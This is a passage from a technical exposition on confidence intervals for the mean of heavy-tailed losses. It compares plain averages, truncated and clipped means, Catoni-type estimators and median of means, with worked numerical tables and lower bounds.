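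| δ | Lemma 3 (constant 3) | Constant 2 | Constant √2 | Reached by a two-point variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 9.65 | 7.37 | 5.85 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 965 | 737 | 585 | 464 |

Each row uses a different two-point variable because the spike has to match n and δ. The Pareto loss with tail index 1.75 is a single fixed distribution and behaves better, but its deviation still grows as a power of 1/δ. This loss has v of about 5.0 at ε = 0.5, and the bound with constant √2 gives widths of 3.7 at δ = 0.01 and 1,710 at δ = 0.000001. One large loss adds at least 0.27 to the average in about one sample in a hundred, and at least 52 in about one sample in a million. The bound is therefore very loose for this distribution.

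All these spikes push the average up. An upper bound on the risk depends on how far the average can fall below the risk, and this deviation has a much narrower bound when losses are never negative.

### Sample sizes

To find how many observations give a chosen width w, solve Lemma 3 for n:

n = ( 3v/(δ·w^(1+ε)) )^(1/ε).

The sample size grows as δ^(−1/ε). Halving δ doubles it at ε = 1, quadruples it at ε = 0.5, and multiplies it by 16 at ε = 0.25. With v = 1, w = 1 and δ = 0.01, the sample sizes for these three values of ε are 300, 90,000 and 8.1 billion.

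The constant affects the required sample size more than it affects the width, because the sample size depends on the constant raised to the power 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, reducing the constant from 3 to 2 cuts the sample size from 90,000 to 40,000, and reducing it to √2 cuts it to 20,000. But even with √2, δ = 0.000001 requires two trillion observations. Under this moment assumption, that rules out the plain average for comparing 10,000 predictors on one sample. For a truncated mean with a suitable level, the sample size grows only in proportion to L.

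### When only the variance is bounded

At ε = 1 the dependence on δ is mildest, and the bound is Chebyshev's: σ·√(1/(nδ)). Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that the plain average cannot do noticeably better over all distributions with a given variance. In the notation used here (Catoni writes the failure probability as 2ε), for every δ up to 1/e there is a distribution with variance σ² for which, with probability at least δ,

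|average − μ| ≥ σ·√(1/(nδ))·( 1 − eδ/n )^((n−1)/2).

The last factor is close to e^(−eδ/2), which is 0.986 at δ = 0.01. So Chebyshev's inequality is within 1.4% of the best possible bound for the plain average at that δ.

Catoni's distribution is a symmetric version of the spike. It puts probability σ²/(2n²η²) on each of nη and −nη and the rest on 0, so a single nonzero observation moves the average by η. With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the spikes are about 986 in size and appear in roughly 1% of samples. In those samples the average is off by 0.0986, just under Chebyshev's width of 0.1.

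Degenne and Mathieu (2024) conclude in *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* that the plain average is not a good estimator for the class of all finite-variance distributions.

That conclusion concerns the whole class, which includes distributions with spikes tailored to n. Catoni points out that the weakness disappears for a fixed distribution as n grows. A user therefore has to know whether n is large enough for their loss.

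### When the plain average is good enough

One answer uses the kurtosis κ = E[(X − μ)⁴]/σ⁴, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Catoni's spike distribution has a kurtosis of about 970,000 in the example above, so even a generous limit on κ excludes it. Given such a limit, Catoni's bound on |average − μ| is, after setting a free parameter to one half and dropping a factor that is practically 1 in the cases below,

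σ·√( 2·ln(4/δ)/n ) + σ·√κ·ln(4/δ)/(3n) + σ·( 2κ/(n³δ) )^(1/4).

The first term is the width a light-tailed average would have. The second is negligible unless n is small. The third contains 1/δ outside a logarithm, but under a fourth root. Relative to σ/√n, the scale of the average, it is (2κ/(nδ))^(1/4), which is small when nδ is large compared with κ. As a rule of thumb, then, the plain average of losses with bounded kurtosis behaves almost like a Gaussian average when δ is well above 1/n. For smaller δ, rare large observations determine the width.

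The change of regime is a property of the average itself, not an artefact of the proof. For σ = 1, n = 10,000 and κ = 10, Catoni's lower bound gives a distribution whose sample average differs from the mean by more than 0.5 with probability 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.065 for a Gaussian at the same probability.

How small δ can be before near-Gaussian behaviour fails depends on what is assumed about the losses. Devroye and colleagues observe that a bounded third moment, relative to σ³, is enough for near-Gaussian behaviour when δ is much larger than n^(−1/2)·(ln n)^(−3/2). At n = 10,000 that threshold is about 0.0004, compared with 1/n = 0.0001 for bounded kurtosis. If |X − μ| never exceeds a fixed multiple of σ, near-Gaussian behaviour extends to exponentially small δ.

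The plain average can perform poorly even when the loss is not strictly heavy-tailed. One of Catoni's simulated variables is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 99% of draws and 30 in the other 1%. All its moments are finite, but its kurtosis is 243.5. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, nδ is 10, well short of the near-Gaussian regime. Catoni reports that better estimators can narrow confidence intervals by more than 25% in simulations of this kind with 100 to 2,000 observations.

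Like u and v, the kurtosis limit has to come from outside the sample.

### The Fuk–Nagaev inequality

Catoni's bound has two essential parts, a light-tailed width and a correction for rare large observations. The inequalities named after Fuk and Nagaev, who published the first of them in 1971, extend this form to a moment of any order q above 2. Mollenhauer and Fiedler (2025), in *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces*, supply explicit constants. Their theorem covers martingales and vectors as well. For the average of independent real observations with E|X − μ|^q ≤ C^q, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

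|average − μ| ≤ σ·√( 2·ln(2/δ)/n ) + c·C·( 2/(δn^(q−1)) )^(1/q),

where c = 1 + 1/(2q) + min(1/q, 1/5), plus q/3 if q exceeds 3. That makes c about 1.37 at q = 3 and 2.66 at q = 4.

The second term is the width that a single large jump would produce. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some observation lies more than nη from the mean is at most n·C^q/(nη)^q. Setting this equal to δ gives η = C·(1/(δn^(q−1)))^(1/q), which is the second term up to constants. Replacing q by 1+ε and C^q by v gives the width in Lemma 3 without the constant 3. When the variance is infinite, there is no finite σ for a light-tailed term, so Lemma 3 has only the jump term.

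The proofs are also similar. Mollenhauer and Fiedler truncate at (nC^q/δ)^(1/q), which has the same form as a = (3vn/δ)^(1/(1+ε)) and increases in the same way when δ decreases.

An older version makes the role of the truncation level more visible. *Exact Moderate and Large Deviations for Linear Processes* (2011) states it for a sum of independent variables with mean zero, after replacing every value above y by zero. For any m ≥ 2, the probability that the truncated sum reaches x is at most

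exp( −α²x²/(2e^m·V) ) + ( A/(βx·y^(m−1)) )^(βx/y).

Here V is the sum of the second moments of the values below y, A is the sum of the m-th moments of the positive values below y, β = m/(m+2) and α = 1 − β. For the full sum, we must also add the probability that some value exceeds y.

If y is a small fraction of x, a truncated sum can reach x only if several values are large at once, and the high exponent βx/y makes this far less likely than one large value. But a low y makes it more likely that some value exceeds y. At y = βx the exponent is 1 and the second term is A/(βx)^m, again the probability of a single jump. V and A involve only values below y, so they are finite for any non-negative loss with a finite mean, even if its variance is infinite.

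The table compares the bounds for σ = 1, n = 10,000 and κ = 10, which means q = 4 and C = 1.78. The Gaussian column gives the exact width for Gaussian observations.

| δ | Gaussian | Catoni, bounded kurtosis | Mollenhauer and Fiedler, q = 4 | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.049 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.065 | 0.74 | 1.8 | 1,000 |

Catoni's bound is narrower than the Fuk–Nagaev bound, but it requires a finite fourth moment. The Fuk–Nagaev bound also works for losses with infinite kurtosis. With E|X − μ|³ ≤ 5 and no bound on higher moments, it gives 0.062 at δ = 0.01 and 0.69 at δ = 0.000001. A bound on the third moment is therefore enough to remove most of the excess width in Chebyshev's column.

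*Deviation inequalities for contractive infinite memory processes* (2024) notes that a better proof cannot, in general, remove the jump term. With a moment of order p ≥ 2, the probability that the average misses by a fixed amount falls like n^(1−p), and this order is optimal even for independent, identically distributed observations. Lemma 3 follows the same pattern below the second moment, since n^(−ε) is n^(1−p) with p = 1+ε.

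How much the jump term matters depends on the tail. *Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and de la Pena, 2020) starts from a bound on the tail, P(X > t) ≤ e^(−I(t)), instead of a bound on a moment. When the variance is finite and the tail falls fast enough, the paper's bound on the probability of a deviation η combines a light-tailed term with n·e^(−I(nη)), which is n times the tail bound at nη. Power-law tails with index above 2 meet both conditions.

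The earlier loss with tail e^(−√x) has variance 20. In a sample of 10,000, the probability that some loss exceeds 530 is about one in a million. Such a loss adds only 0.053 to the average, while ordinary Gaussian fluctuation at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.22. By this rough comparison, a single large loss moves the average more than ordinary fluctuation does only when δ is below about 10⁻²⁶. Although Chernoff's method fails for this loss, the plain average needs no truncation at any δ a user is likely to choose.

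## Choosing the truncation level

We now truncate the data themselves at a level B. For the plain average, we used the level a only in the proof, and every observation stayed in the average. With a suitable B, the width of the confidence interval around the truncated mean depends on δ only through L = ln(1/δ).

### Three terms for a single level

Fix B before looking at the sample, and suppose E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u. Let Y equal X when |X| ≤ B and 0 otherwise. The truncated mean is the average of the Y's. It misses μ for two reasons: the average of the Y's differs from E[Y] by chance, and E[Y] differs from μ because of the truncation. The two inequalities from the proof for the plain average control both, now applied to X instead of X − μ:

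- Beyond B, |x| ≤ |x|^(1+ε)/B^ε, so the truncation bias is at most u/B^ε.
- Up to B, x² ≤ |x|^(1+ε)·B^(1−ε), so the second moment of Y is at most u·B^(1−ε).

Bernstein's inequality, with this second moment and the range B, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

μ − truncated mean ≤ u/B^ε + √( 2u·B^(1−ε)·L/n ) + BL/(3n),

and the same bound holds for the upper deviation. Call the three terms the bias, the fluctuation and the range term. Raising B reduces the bias and increases the range term. It also increases the fluctuation, except at ε = 1, where the fluctuation does not depend on B.

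A simple way to choose B is to set u/B^ε equal to BL/n. This gives B^(1+ε) = un/L, or

B = (un/L)^(1/(1+ε)).

Let W = u^(1/(1+ε))·(L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). Substituting B into the three terms turns them into W, √2·W and W/3, so the width is

(1 + √2 + 1/3)·W ≈ 2.75·W.

For u = 1, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the truncation level is 168. The bias is at most 0.077, the fluctuation 0.109 and the range term 0.026, for a total of 0.21. The best bound for the plain average under the same conditions is 1.26.

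Some distributions attain the bias bound. Suppose a loss takes a value just above 168 with probability L/n, or 0.00046, and is otherwise 0. Its moment of order 1.5 is 1 and its mean is 0.077, but the truncated mean is 0 in every sample, so the bias is 0.077 in size. The spikes that are worst for the plain average bias the truncated mean much less. A spike of 10,100 with probability 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ has a mean of only 0.01, so removing it introduces a bias of only that size.

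*Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) uses the same level and gets the constants 1, √2 and 4/3, which it rounds up to a total of 4. Its range term is four times as large because the proof subtracts the mean from Y before applying Bernstein's inequality, which doubles the range, and uses a looser form of the inequality, which doubles the term again. The paper also shows that if the observations are independent and u bounds the raw moment of each one, the interval covers the average of their means even when their distributions differ. This is useful for a test set that mixes examples from several sources in fixed proportions.

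### Levels that grow with the observation's index

Lemma 1 of Bubeck and colleagues has a constant of 4 because it uses a different level for each observation. The t-th observation has the level

B_t = (ut/L)^(1/(1+ε)),

which reaches the single level above only at t = n. Earlier observations have lower levels and so more bias. The t-th bias is at most u^(1/(1+ε))·(L/t)^(ε/(1+ε)), and averaging over t gives at most (1+ε)·W instead of W. For the other two terms, the proof uses the largest level, B_n, throughout. The total constant is therefore 1 + ε + √2 + 1/3, which is 3.25 at ε = 0.5 and 3.75 at ε = 1. The lemma rounds this up to 4 for every ε.

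Part of the increase in the constant comes from the proof, which uses the largest second moment over the levels. Averaging the second moments instead reduces the √2 to about √(1+ε). At ε = 0.5, the constant is then about 3.06, which is 11% more than for a single level.

Growing levels have an advantage when n is unknown in advance. This is the case in the bandit problems that Bubeck and colleagues study, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward, without knowing beforehand how often it will choose each one. Since B_t does not depend on n, an algorithm with a fixed δ can process each reward as it arrives and keep only a running sum. In Bubeck and colleagues' algorithm, however, δ shrinks over the rounds. This lowers the levels for old rewards, so a reward that was once below its level may later have to be removed from the sum.

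Growing levels have no such benefit for a test set of known size, and they make the estimate depend on the order of the data. With u = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the first observation becomes zero if it exceeds 0.36, the hundredth if it exceeds 7.8 and the ten-thousandth if it exceeds 168.

### The cost of a wrong level

Suppose the level is c times the balanced one. The three terms change at different rates, and the constant becomes

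c^(−ε) + √2·c^((1−ε)/2) + c/3.

| Level relative to (un/L)^(1/(1+ε)) | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 42 | 38 | 35 |

At ε = 0.5, a truncation level ten times too low makes the interval 45% wider, and a level ten times too high makes it a little more than twice as wide. Moderate errors have little effect on the width. Because of the range term, a level that is too high widens the interval by about as much for every ε, but one that is too low widens it much more when the variance is finite, because the bias then grows in proportion to 1/c.

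The balanced level does not quite minimize the constant. At ε = 0.5, the best c is about 0.75, which lowers the constant from 2.75 to 2.72. At ε = 1, the best c is √3, which gives a constant of 2.57. The gain is larger for very heavy tails. At ε = 0.25, c = 0.21 gives a constant of 2.33.

A truncation level that is right for one sample size is too low for a larger one. The level in the example with n = 10,000 was 168. If the sample grows to a million and the level stays at 168, the width falls from 0.21 to 0.088, but 0.077 of that is bias, which more data cannot reduce. Raising the level to 3,613 cuts the width to 0.046.

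A mistake in u is more serious than a mistake in B, because u also appears in the stated width. Suppose the true moment is ten times the assumed u, with ε = 0.5. The level is then 0.22 times the balanced one, and the constant rises only from 2.75 to 3.19. But the user computes W from the wrong u, so W is 4.6 times too small. The width the theory supports is 5.4 times the stated one. The truncated mean is still a reasonable estimate, but its interval no longer has a guarantee. If u is instead ten times too large, the guarantee holds and the stated interval is 4.6 times as wide as it needs to be.

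Choosing B after looking at the sample also breaks the guarantee, because the Y's are then no longer independent. A user who wants to try m levels can fix them in advance and replace L with L + ln m, so that all m intervals hold simultaneously. For ten levels at δ = 0.01, this replaces L = 4.6 with 6.9.

### How many points the level removes

By Markov's inequality, the probability that |X| exceeds B is at most u/B^(1+ε), which equals L/n at the balanced level. Truncation therefore removes at most L of the n points on average, which is 4.6 points at δ = 0.01 and 13.8 at δ = 0.000001, regardless of n. The trimmed mean of Oliveira and colleagues drops a similar number from each end, 6 and 16 points at the same two values of δ. If the truncation level instead grows through the sample, the bound is much larger, about 40 points at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, mostly from the early part of the sample.

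A user who does not know u cannot compute B but can still choose how many points to drop. *Visible Tails* (2026) does this when both ε and u are unknown. It proves that dropping a preset number of the largest observations puts the cut-off between two fixed quantiles of the distribution, except with a probability that falls exponentially in that number.

The number of points removed also gives a convenient way to compare levels. Let k be the largest number that truncation may remove on average, so that B = (un/k)^(1/(1+ε)). The width is then

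u^(1/(1+ε))·(k/n)^(ε/(1+ε))·( 1 + √(2L/k) + L/(3k) ).

Setting k = L gives the balanced level, where the bracket is the constant 2.75. As δ falls, the width grows like L^(ε/(1+ε)), which is the cube root of L when ε = 0.5.

When **k = 1**, the level is (un)^(1/(1+ε)), which does not depend on δ, and the bracket is 1 + √(2L) + L/3. The width now grows in proportion to L when δ is very small, but the same estimate has a valid interval for each δ, so a user can report it with both a 95% and a 99.9% interval. For the plain average, this level led to a width proportional to 1/δ because the largest observations stayed in the average.

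**Setting k = δ/3** gives the level from the proof for the plain average, with u in place of v. This level is so high that truncation changes a sample with probability at most δ/3, so the truncated mean is nearly always the plain average and has the same problem. For u = 1, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the level is about 20,800, and the range term in Bernstein's inequality is already 3.2. Chebyshev's inequality gives a smaller width, the 2.08 of Lemma 3, which grows like δ^(−1/(1+ε)).

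Mulumudi and colleagues use the level with k = 1 to bound an excess risk, where risk means the average of the worst share of losses rather than all losses. Their constant is 1/ε + √(8L) + 2L/3. The last two terms are twice those above because an excess risk compares two predictors. The first term is the bias factor from integrating Markov's tail bound above B. It equals 4 at ε = 0.25, while the inequality in the first bullet point gives a factor of 1 for any ε.

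The same choice between a tuned and an untuned level arises for smoother forms of truncation. Catoni (2009), in *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables*, assumes a finite variance, starts from a guess at the mean and passes each scaled distance x from the guess through the function

T(x) = ½·ln( (1 + x + x²/2) / (1 − x + x²/2) ).

T(x) is almost x near zero, peaks at 0.88 when x = √2, and then falls back towards 0, so very large observations have almost no influence. With a scale tuned to δ, the main term of the width is √(2vL/n). With a scale independent of δ, it is (1 + L)·√(v/(2n)), which is 1.3 times as large at δ = 0.01 and twice as large at δ = 0.000001. Catoni remarks that the untuned estimate has exponentially small tails even when the data do not.

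The narrowest intervals require some dependence on δ. Van Parys and Zwart (2026) note in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* that no single estimator is best across a wide range of δ when only the variance is bounded. For moderate δ, however, the untuned level makes the interval only slightly wider. With hard truncation at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it even gives a slightly narrower interval than the balanced level, 5.6·√(u/n) against 5.9·√(u/n), because it is closer to the best level.

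### Plain and truncated averages compared

The table shows one-sided widths of the truncated mean for u = v = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5. The fourth column uses the truncation level (un)^(1/(1+ε)), which is 464 here. The last column repeats the deviation that the plain average reaches with probability δ for a suitable two-point variable.

| δ | Tuned level | Width, tuned | Width, level 464 | Plain average, Lemma 3 | Plain average, reached |
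|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 223 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 168 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 2.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 9.65 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 965 | 464 |

Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 widens the tuned interval by two thirds. A two-sided interval replaces L with ln(2/δ), which raises the 0.21 to 0.22. The last column is a lower limit for the plain average, so a better proof could not close the gap at any of these values of δ.

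As δ falls, the tuned level for the truncated mean falls, whereas the level in the proof for the plain average rises. A smaller δ increases the fluctuation and range terms for the truncated mean, so a lower level gives a smaller total bound even though it adds bias.

For large δ, truncation may not be worthwhile. At ε = 0.5 and u = v, the two-sided truncated width is smaller than the best plain width (the one with constant √2) only when δ is below about 0.2, whatever the sample size. At ε = 1, where the plain width comes from Chebyshev's inequality, the threshold is about 0.03. For a single 95% interval (δ = 0.05) on finite-variance losses, the plain average therefore gives a narrower interval.

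To find the sample size for a chosen width w, solve the width formula for n:

n = L·( 2.75^(1+ε)·u / w^(1+ε) )^(1/ε).

For w = 0.1, δ = 0.01, u = 1 and ε = 0.5, about 96,000 points suffice for the truncated mean. Lemma 3 requires 90 million for the plain average, or 20 million with the constant √2. If δ falls to 0.000001, the truncated mean needs 287,000 points, three times as many, while the plain average needs two quadrillion even with the constant √2.

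These are worst-case figures, and the advantage on a particular distribution can be much smaller. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* simulates a broker who learns to set prices for a million pairs of traders whose valuations have infinite variance. One version knows the true moments and estimates with tuned truncation. Another uses ordinary least squares, which doesn't truncate. The paper measures how fast cumulative loss grows near the end of the run, as a power of the number of rounds. With noise from a Student t distribution, the exponent is 0.73 with truncation and 0.82 without at 1.2 degrees of freedom, 0.33 and 0.46 at 1.5, and 0.21 and 0.23 at 1.8. With noise from a Lomax distribution, which also has a power-law tail, truncation is slightly worse, at 0.45 against 0.44.

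### Clipping and centring

Clipping at B, instead of replacing large values with zero, gives a narrower interval at no extra cost. The second moment of the clipped variable still satisfies the same bound, but a value x above B now loses only x − B. This is at most K·x^(1+ε)/B^ε, where

K = ε^ε/(1+ε)^(1+ε),

so the bias falls from u/B^ε to K·u/B^ε. K is 0.38 at ε = 0.5 and 0.25 at ε = 1. The total constant drops from 2.75 to 2.13 and 2.00 respectively. With clipping a lower level pays off, and at ε = 0.5 a level of 0.29 times the balanced one gives 1.85.

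The same factor K appears in Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces*, who also remove the dependence on where zero lies. They use the first k observations to compute a pilot estimate of the mean, clip the remaining ones at a fixed distance from it, and average those. Their width depends on the central moment bound v and on a bound r for the error of the pilot. For real-valued data it is

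2·( C·(v + r^(1+ε)) )^(1/(1+ε)) · ( ln(2/δ₁)/(n − k) )^(ε/(1+ε)),

where C is 2.10 at ε = 0.5. The interval fails with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂, where δ₂ is the failure probability of the pilot's own bound. The factor 2 comes from choosing the clipping distance so that two terms are equal. The exact minimum would give 1.89 at ε = 0.5.

When r is small, the constant in front of v^(1/(1+ε)) is about 3.3, which is worse than 2.75, so the pilot is worthwhile only if u is much larger than v. For example, adding 100 to every value of the Pareto loss with tail index 1.75 raises the raw moment of order 1.5 above 1,000, and truncation around zero then gives a width of about 22 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. With 1,000 observations for a pilot average and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.005, the bound from Whitehouse and colleagues guarantees a width of 5.9. With an exact pilot, the width would be 0.84. Most of the difference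 comes from using a plain average as the pilot, since its error bound is 20. Subtracting a constant chosen in advance needs no pilot.

### Losses that are never negative

For non-negative losses, each side of the interval needs only two of the three terms. Truncation cannot raise the expected value, so the bias does not contribute to the upper deviation, and the constant is √2 + 1/3, or about 1.75. The lower deviation has no range term, however large B is, because e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2 for y ≥ 0, and Chernoff's method then gives only the fluctuation term. Adding the bias gives a constant of 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

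Consequently, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ truncated mean + 2.41·W.

The plain average of non-negative losses is never below the truncated mean, so the same inequality holds with the plain average in its place. An upper bound on the risk can therefore depend logarithmically on δ without truncation. Truncation still helps, because the bound that uses the truncated mean is never higher, and it is much lower when the sample contains a huge loss. For a lower bound on the risk, truncation is essential, since one huge loss can raise the plain average far above the risk.

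Van Parys and Zwart study the upper deviation of non-negative data, clipped at (n/L)^(1/(1+ε)). This level does not depend on u, but the width still does. For u = 1 and ε = 0.5, their constant is 3.54, about twice the 1.75 above. They also prove that if L/n tends to zero, the probability that the clipped average minus their correction falls short of the mean by a fixed amount shrinks exponentially in n, at the same rate as for the plain average.

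### A worked interval for the Pareto loss

Take n = 10,000 draws of the Pareto loss with tail index 1.75, whose mean is 2.33, and δ = 0.01. At ε = 0.5, u is 7 and the level is

B = (7 × 10,000/4.605)^(2/3) ≈ 614.

The bias is at most 7/√614 = 0.28, the fluctuation is 0.40 and the range term is 0.09, so the width is 0.78. The best bound for the plain average has width 3.7. At δ = 0.000001, the width is 1.12 for the truncated average and 1,710 for the plain average.

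Since the distribution is known here, we can compare the bounds with the true values. A loss exceeds 614 with probability 0.000013, so truncation removes 0.13 points on average, not 4.6. About seven samples in eight contain nothing to remove, and in those the truncated mean and the plain average are the same number. The true bias is

(1.75/0.75)·B^(−0.75) = 0.019,

against a bound of 0.28. The second moment of the truncated loss is 28, against a bound of 173. The standard deviation of the truncated mean is only 0.047, so the typical error is far smaller than the width. The interval is this wide because it has to cover every distribution with a moment of order 1.5 up to 7, including the two-point variable that attains the bias bound.

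For a two-sided interval, we replace L with ln 200 = 5.30, which gives a truncation level of 559 and W = 0.296. If the truncated mean is 2.31, the general formula gives 2.31 ± 0.81, or 1.50 to 3.12. Because losses are never negative, we can instead subtract 1.75·W and add 2.41·W, which gives 1.79 to 3.02.

Nothing so far required ε to be 0.5. Every ε below 0.75 gives a valid interval for this loss, with its own level:

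| ε | u | Level B | True bias | Bound on the bias | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 1,048 | 0.013 | 0.48 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 614 | 0.019 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 11.7 | 565 | 0.020 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 743 | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The true bias barely changes between the first row and the last, but the moment bound's tightness does. When ε exceeds about 0.6, the growth of u outweighs the faster rate in n. A suitable ε can be chosen by computing u^(1/(1+ε))·(L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)) for several values of ε and taking the one that gives the smallest result. This uses only n, δ and the moment bounds, so it does not affect the guarantee as long as those bounds come from outside the sample.

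For this loss at δ = 0.01, the best ε is about 0.45 with 100 observations, 0.59 with 10,000 and 0.64 with a million. With a million observations, keeping ε = 0.5 gives a width of 0.17, compared with 0.12 at the best ε.

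## The best possible width, and estimators that need less knowledge

The truncated mean gives a confidence bound of width 2.75·W, where W = u^(1/(1+ε))·(L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). A better estimator can reduce the constant 2.75 but not W, because two distributions whose means are about 2W apart can produce identical samples with probability δ. Truncation also requires knowing both ε and u in advance, while other estimators do not require both.

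### A lower bound for every estimator

Under one distribution, a loss is 168 with probability 0.00046 and otherwise 0. Under a second, it is −168 with the same probability and otherwise 0. Both have an absolute moment of order 1.5 equal to 1, and their means are 0.077 and −0.077.

With n = 10,000, each of the two distributions produces a sample of all zeros 1% of the time. Any estimate from that sample is at least 0.077 away from one of the two means, so the estimator misses by 0.077 or more in at least 1% of samples for at least one of the distributions. W is also 0.077 here, so no estimator can have a noticeably smaller width than W at δ = 0.01.

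The general case works the same way. Let the nonzero value be c, with probability p. A sample of zeros has probability (1 − p)^n, which equals δ when p is about L/n. The moment condition c^(1+ε)·p = u then fixes c, and the mean is

cp = u^(1/(1+ε))·p^(ε/(1+ε)) ≈ W.

Devroye and colleagues use this pair of scaled Bernoulli distributions to prove their Theorem 3.1. In the notation used here (they write α for ε and M for v), it covers n > 5 and δ between 2e^(−n/4) and 1/2. For every estimator, some distribution with central moment v makes the error exceed

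v^(1/(1+ε))·( ln(2/δ)/n )^(ε/(1+ε))

with probability at least δ. The order is right, but the printed proof does not support the constant. It sets p = (2/n)·ln(2/δ) and needs a sample of zeros to have probability 2δ. With that p the probability is only about δ²/4, or 0.000025 instead of 0.02 at δ = 0.01.

Degenne and Mathieu noticed the slip and give the corrected bound as the printed one times 2^(−(1−ε)/(1+ε)), which is 0.79 at ε = 0.5. They also prove a theorem by a different method. It has ln(1/(2δ)) in place of ln(2/δ) and a factor of 2^(−1/(1+ε)) that rises to 1 as L/n tends to zero, and it needs no lower limit on δ. In the example, the printed bound is 0.081 and the corrected one is 0.064. The argument above gives 0.077 because an estimator without internal randomness returns the same number for every sample of zeros, so we don't have to split the failure probability between the two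 distributions.

Truncation therefore has the optimal order in n, u and δ. The remaining constant factor still matters, because at ε = 0.5 a factor of 2.75 in width is a factor of 21 in sample size. For a width of 0.1 with u = 1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound on the sample size is about 4,600 observations, while the truncated mean needs about 96,000.

### Catoni-type estimators and the sharp constant

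Catoni's estimator for losses with finite variance closes most of this gap, and three groups extended it to infinite variance between 2020 and 2022. The estimate is the number θ that solves

ψ((X₁ − θ)/λ) + … + ψ((Xₙ − θ)/λ) = 0,

where λ is a scale and ψ is an increasing function that satisfies

−ln(1 − x + C|x|^(1+ε)) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ ln(1 + x + C|x|^(1+ε)).

The function ψ(x) is close to x near zero but grows only logarithmically, so a huge loss has little influence on θ. If ψ(x) were equal to x, the solution θ would be the plain average.

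The estimate exceeds μ + w only if the sum is still non-negative at θ = μ + w. Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of that sum gives a product of n factors. By the upper limit on ψ, each factor is at most

1 − w/λ + C·E|X − μ − w|^(1+ε)/λ^(1+ε).

For small w, the expectation is close to v. The probability of the deviation is then at most δ if w is at least

λL/n + C·v/λ^ε.

The first term grows with the scale and the second shrinks, much like the range term and the bias of the truncated mean. Minimising over λ gives the width S·v^(1/(1+ε))·(L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)), with

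S = (1+ε)·C^(1/(1+ε)) / ε^(ε/(1+ε)).

A smaller C is better, but if C is too small, the lower limit on ψ rises above the upper one. The smallest C that works is

C = ( ε/(1+ε) )^((1+ε)/2) · ( (1−ε)/ε )^((1−ε)/2),

which is 0.44 at ε = 0.5. Substituting it simplifies the constant to

S = √(1+ε)·(1−ε)^( (1−ε)/(2+2ε) ).

This is 1.03 at ε = 0.25 and 1.09 at ε = 0.5, and it tends to √2 as ε approaches 1. One of the three groups used C = 1/(1+ε) instead, which gives 1.44 at ε = 0.5.

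Van Parys and Zwart prove that no estimator has a smaller constant than S, which they write as L(α) with α = 1+ε, when n tends to infinity first and δ then tends to zero. Their proof also compares two mirror-image distributions, but each takes the three values −a, 0 and a. In the two-point example, a single nonzero observation identifies the true distribution, whereas in theirs, at ε = 0.5, about 7% of the nonzero observations have the misleading sign. This makes the two distributions harder to tell apart and raises the constant from 1 to 1.09.

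The constant in their lower bound approaches its limit slowly as δ shrinks. For large n, it is 0.94 at δ = 0.01 and 1.03 at δ = 0.000001. At δ = 0.01, the two-point pair gives a stronger bound, with a constant of 1.

The constant 2.75 for truncation multiplies u^(1/(1+ε)), while the constant 1.09 multiplies v^(1/(1+ε)). When u and v are equal, truncation gives 2.5 times the best possible width in the limit, and clipping at its best level, with a constant of 1.85, gives 1.7 times. Assuming a bound on the raw moment instead of the central one does not make the problem easier in the limit, because the means of the hard distributions shrink to zero and their raw and central moments then agree.

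The gap is larger for a loss whose mean is far from zero. The Pareto loss with tail index 1.75 has u = 7 and v of about 5.0 at ε = 0.5. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the two-sided width is 0.81 for the truncated mean and at most 0.28 for the Catoni-type estimator, including the correction for nonzero w. But choosing λ requires knowing ε, v and δ.

### Median of means

The median of means needs less knowledge of the distribution. It divides the data into k blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the k averages. For the ten losses from the introduction, with 40.1 in last place, five blocks of two have averages 0.35, 0.50, 0.35, 0.40 and 20.4. The median is 0.40, while the plain average is 4.40. The huge loss distorts only its own block's average, and making it even larger would not change the median.

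Lemma 2 of Bubeck and colleagues uses k = 8L + 1 blocks, rounded down and capped at n/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate exceeds μ by at most

(12v)^(1/(1+ε))·( (16L + 2)/n )^(ε/(1+ε)),

and the lower deviation has the same bound. The proof has two steps:

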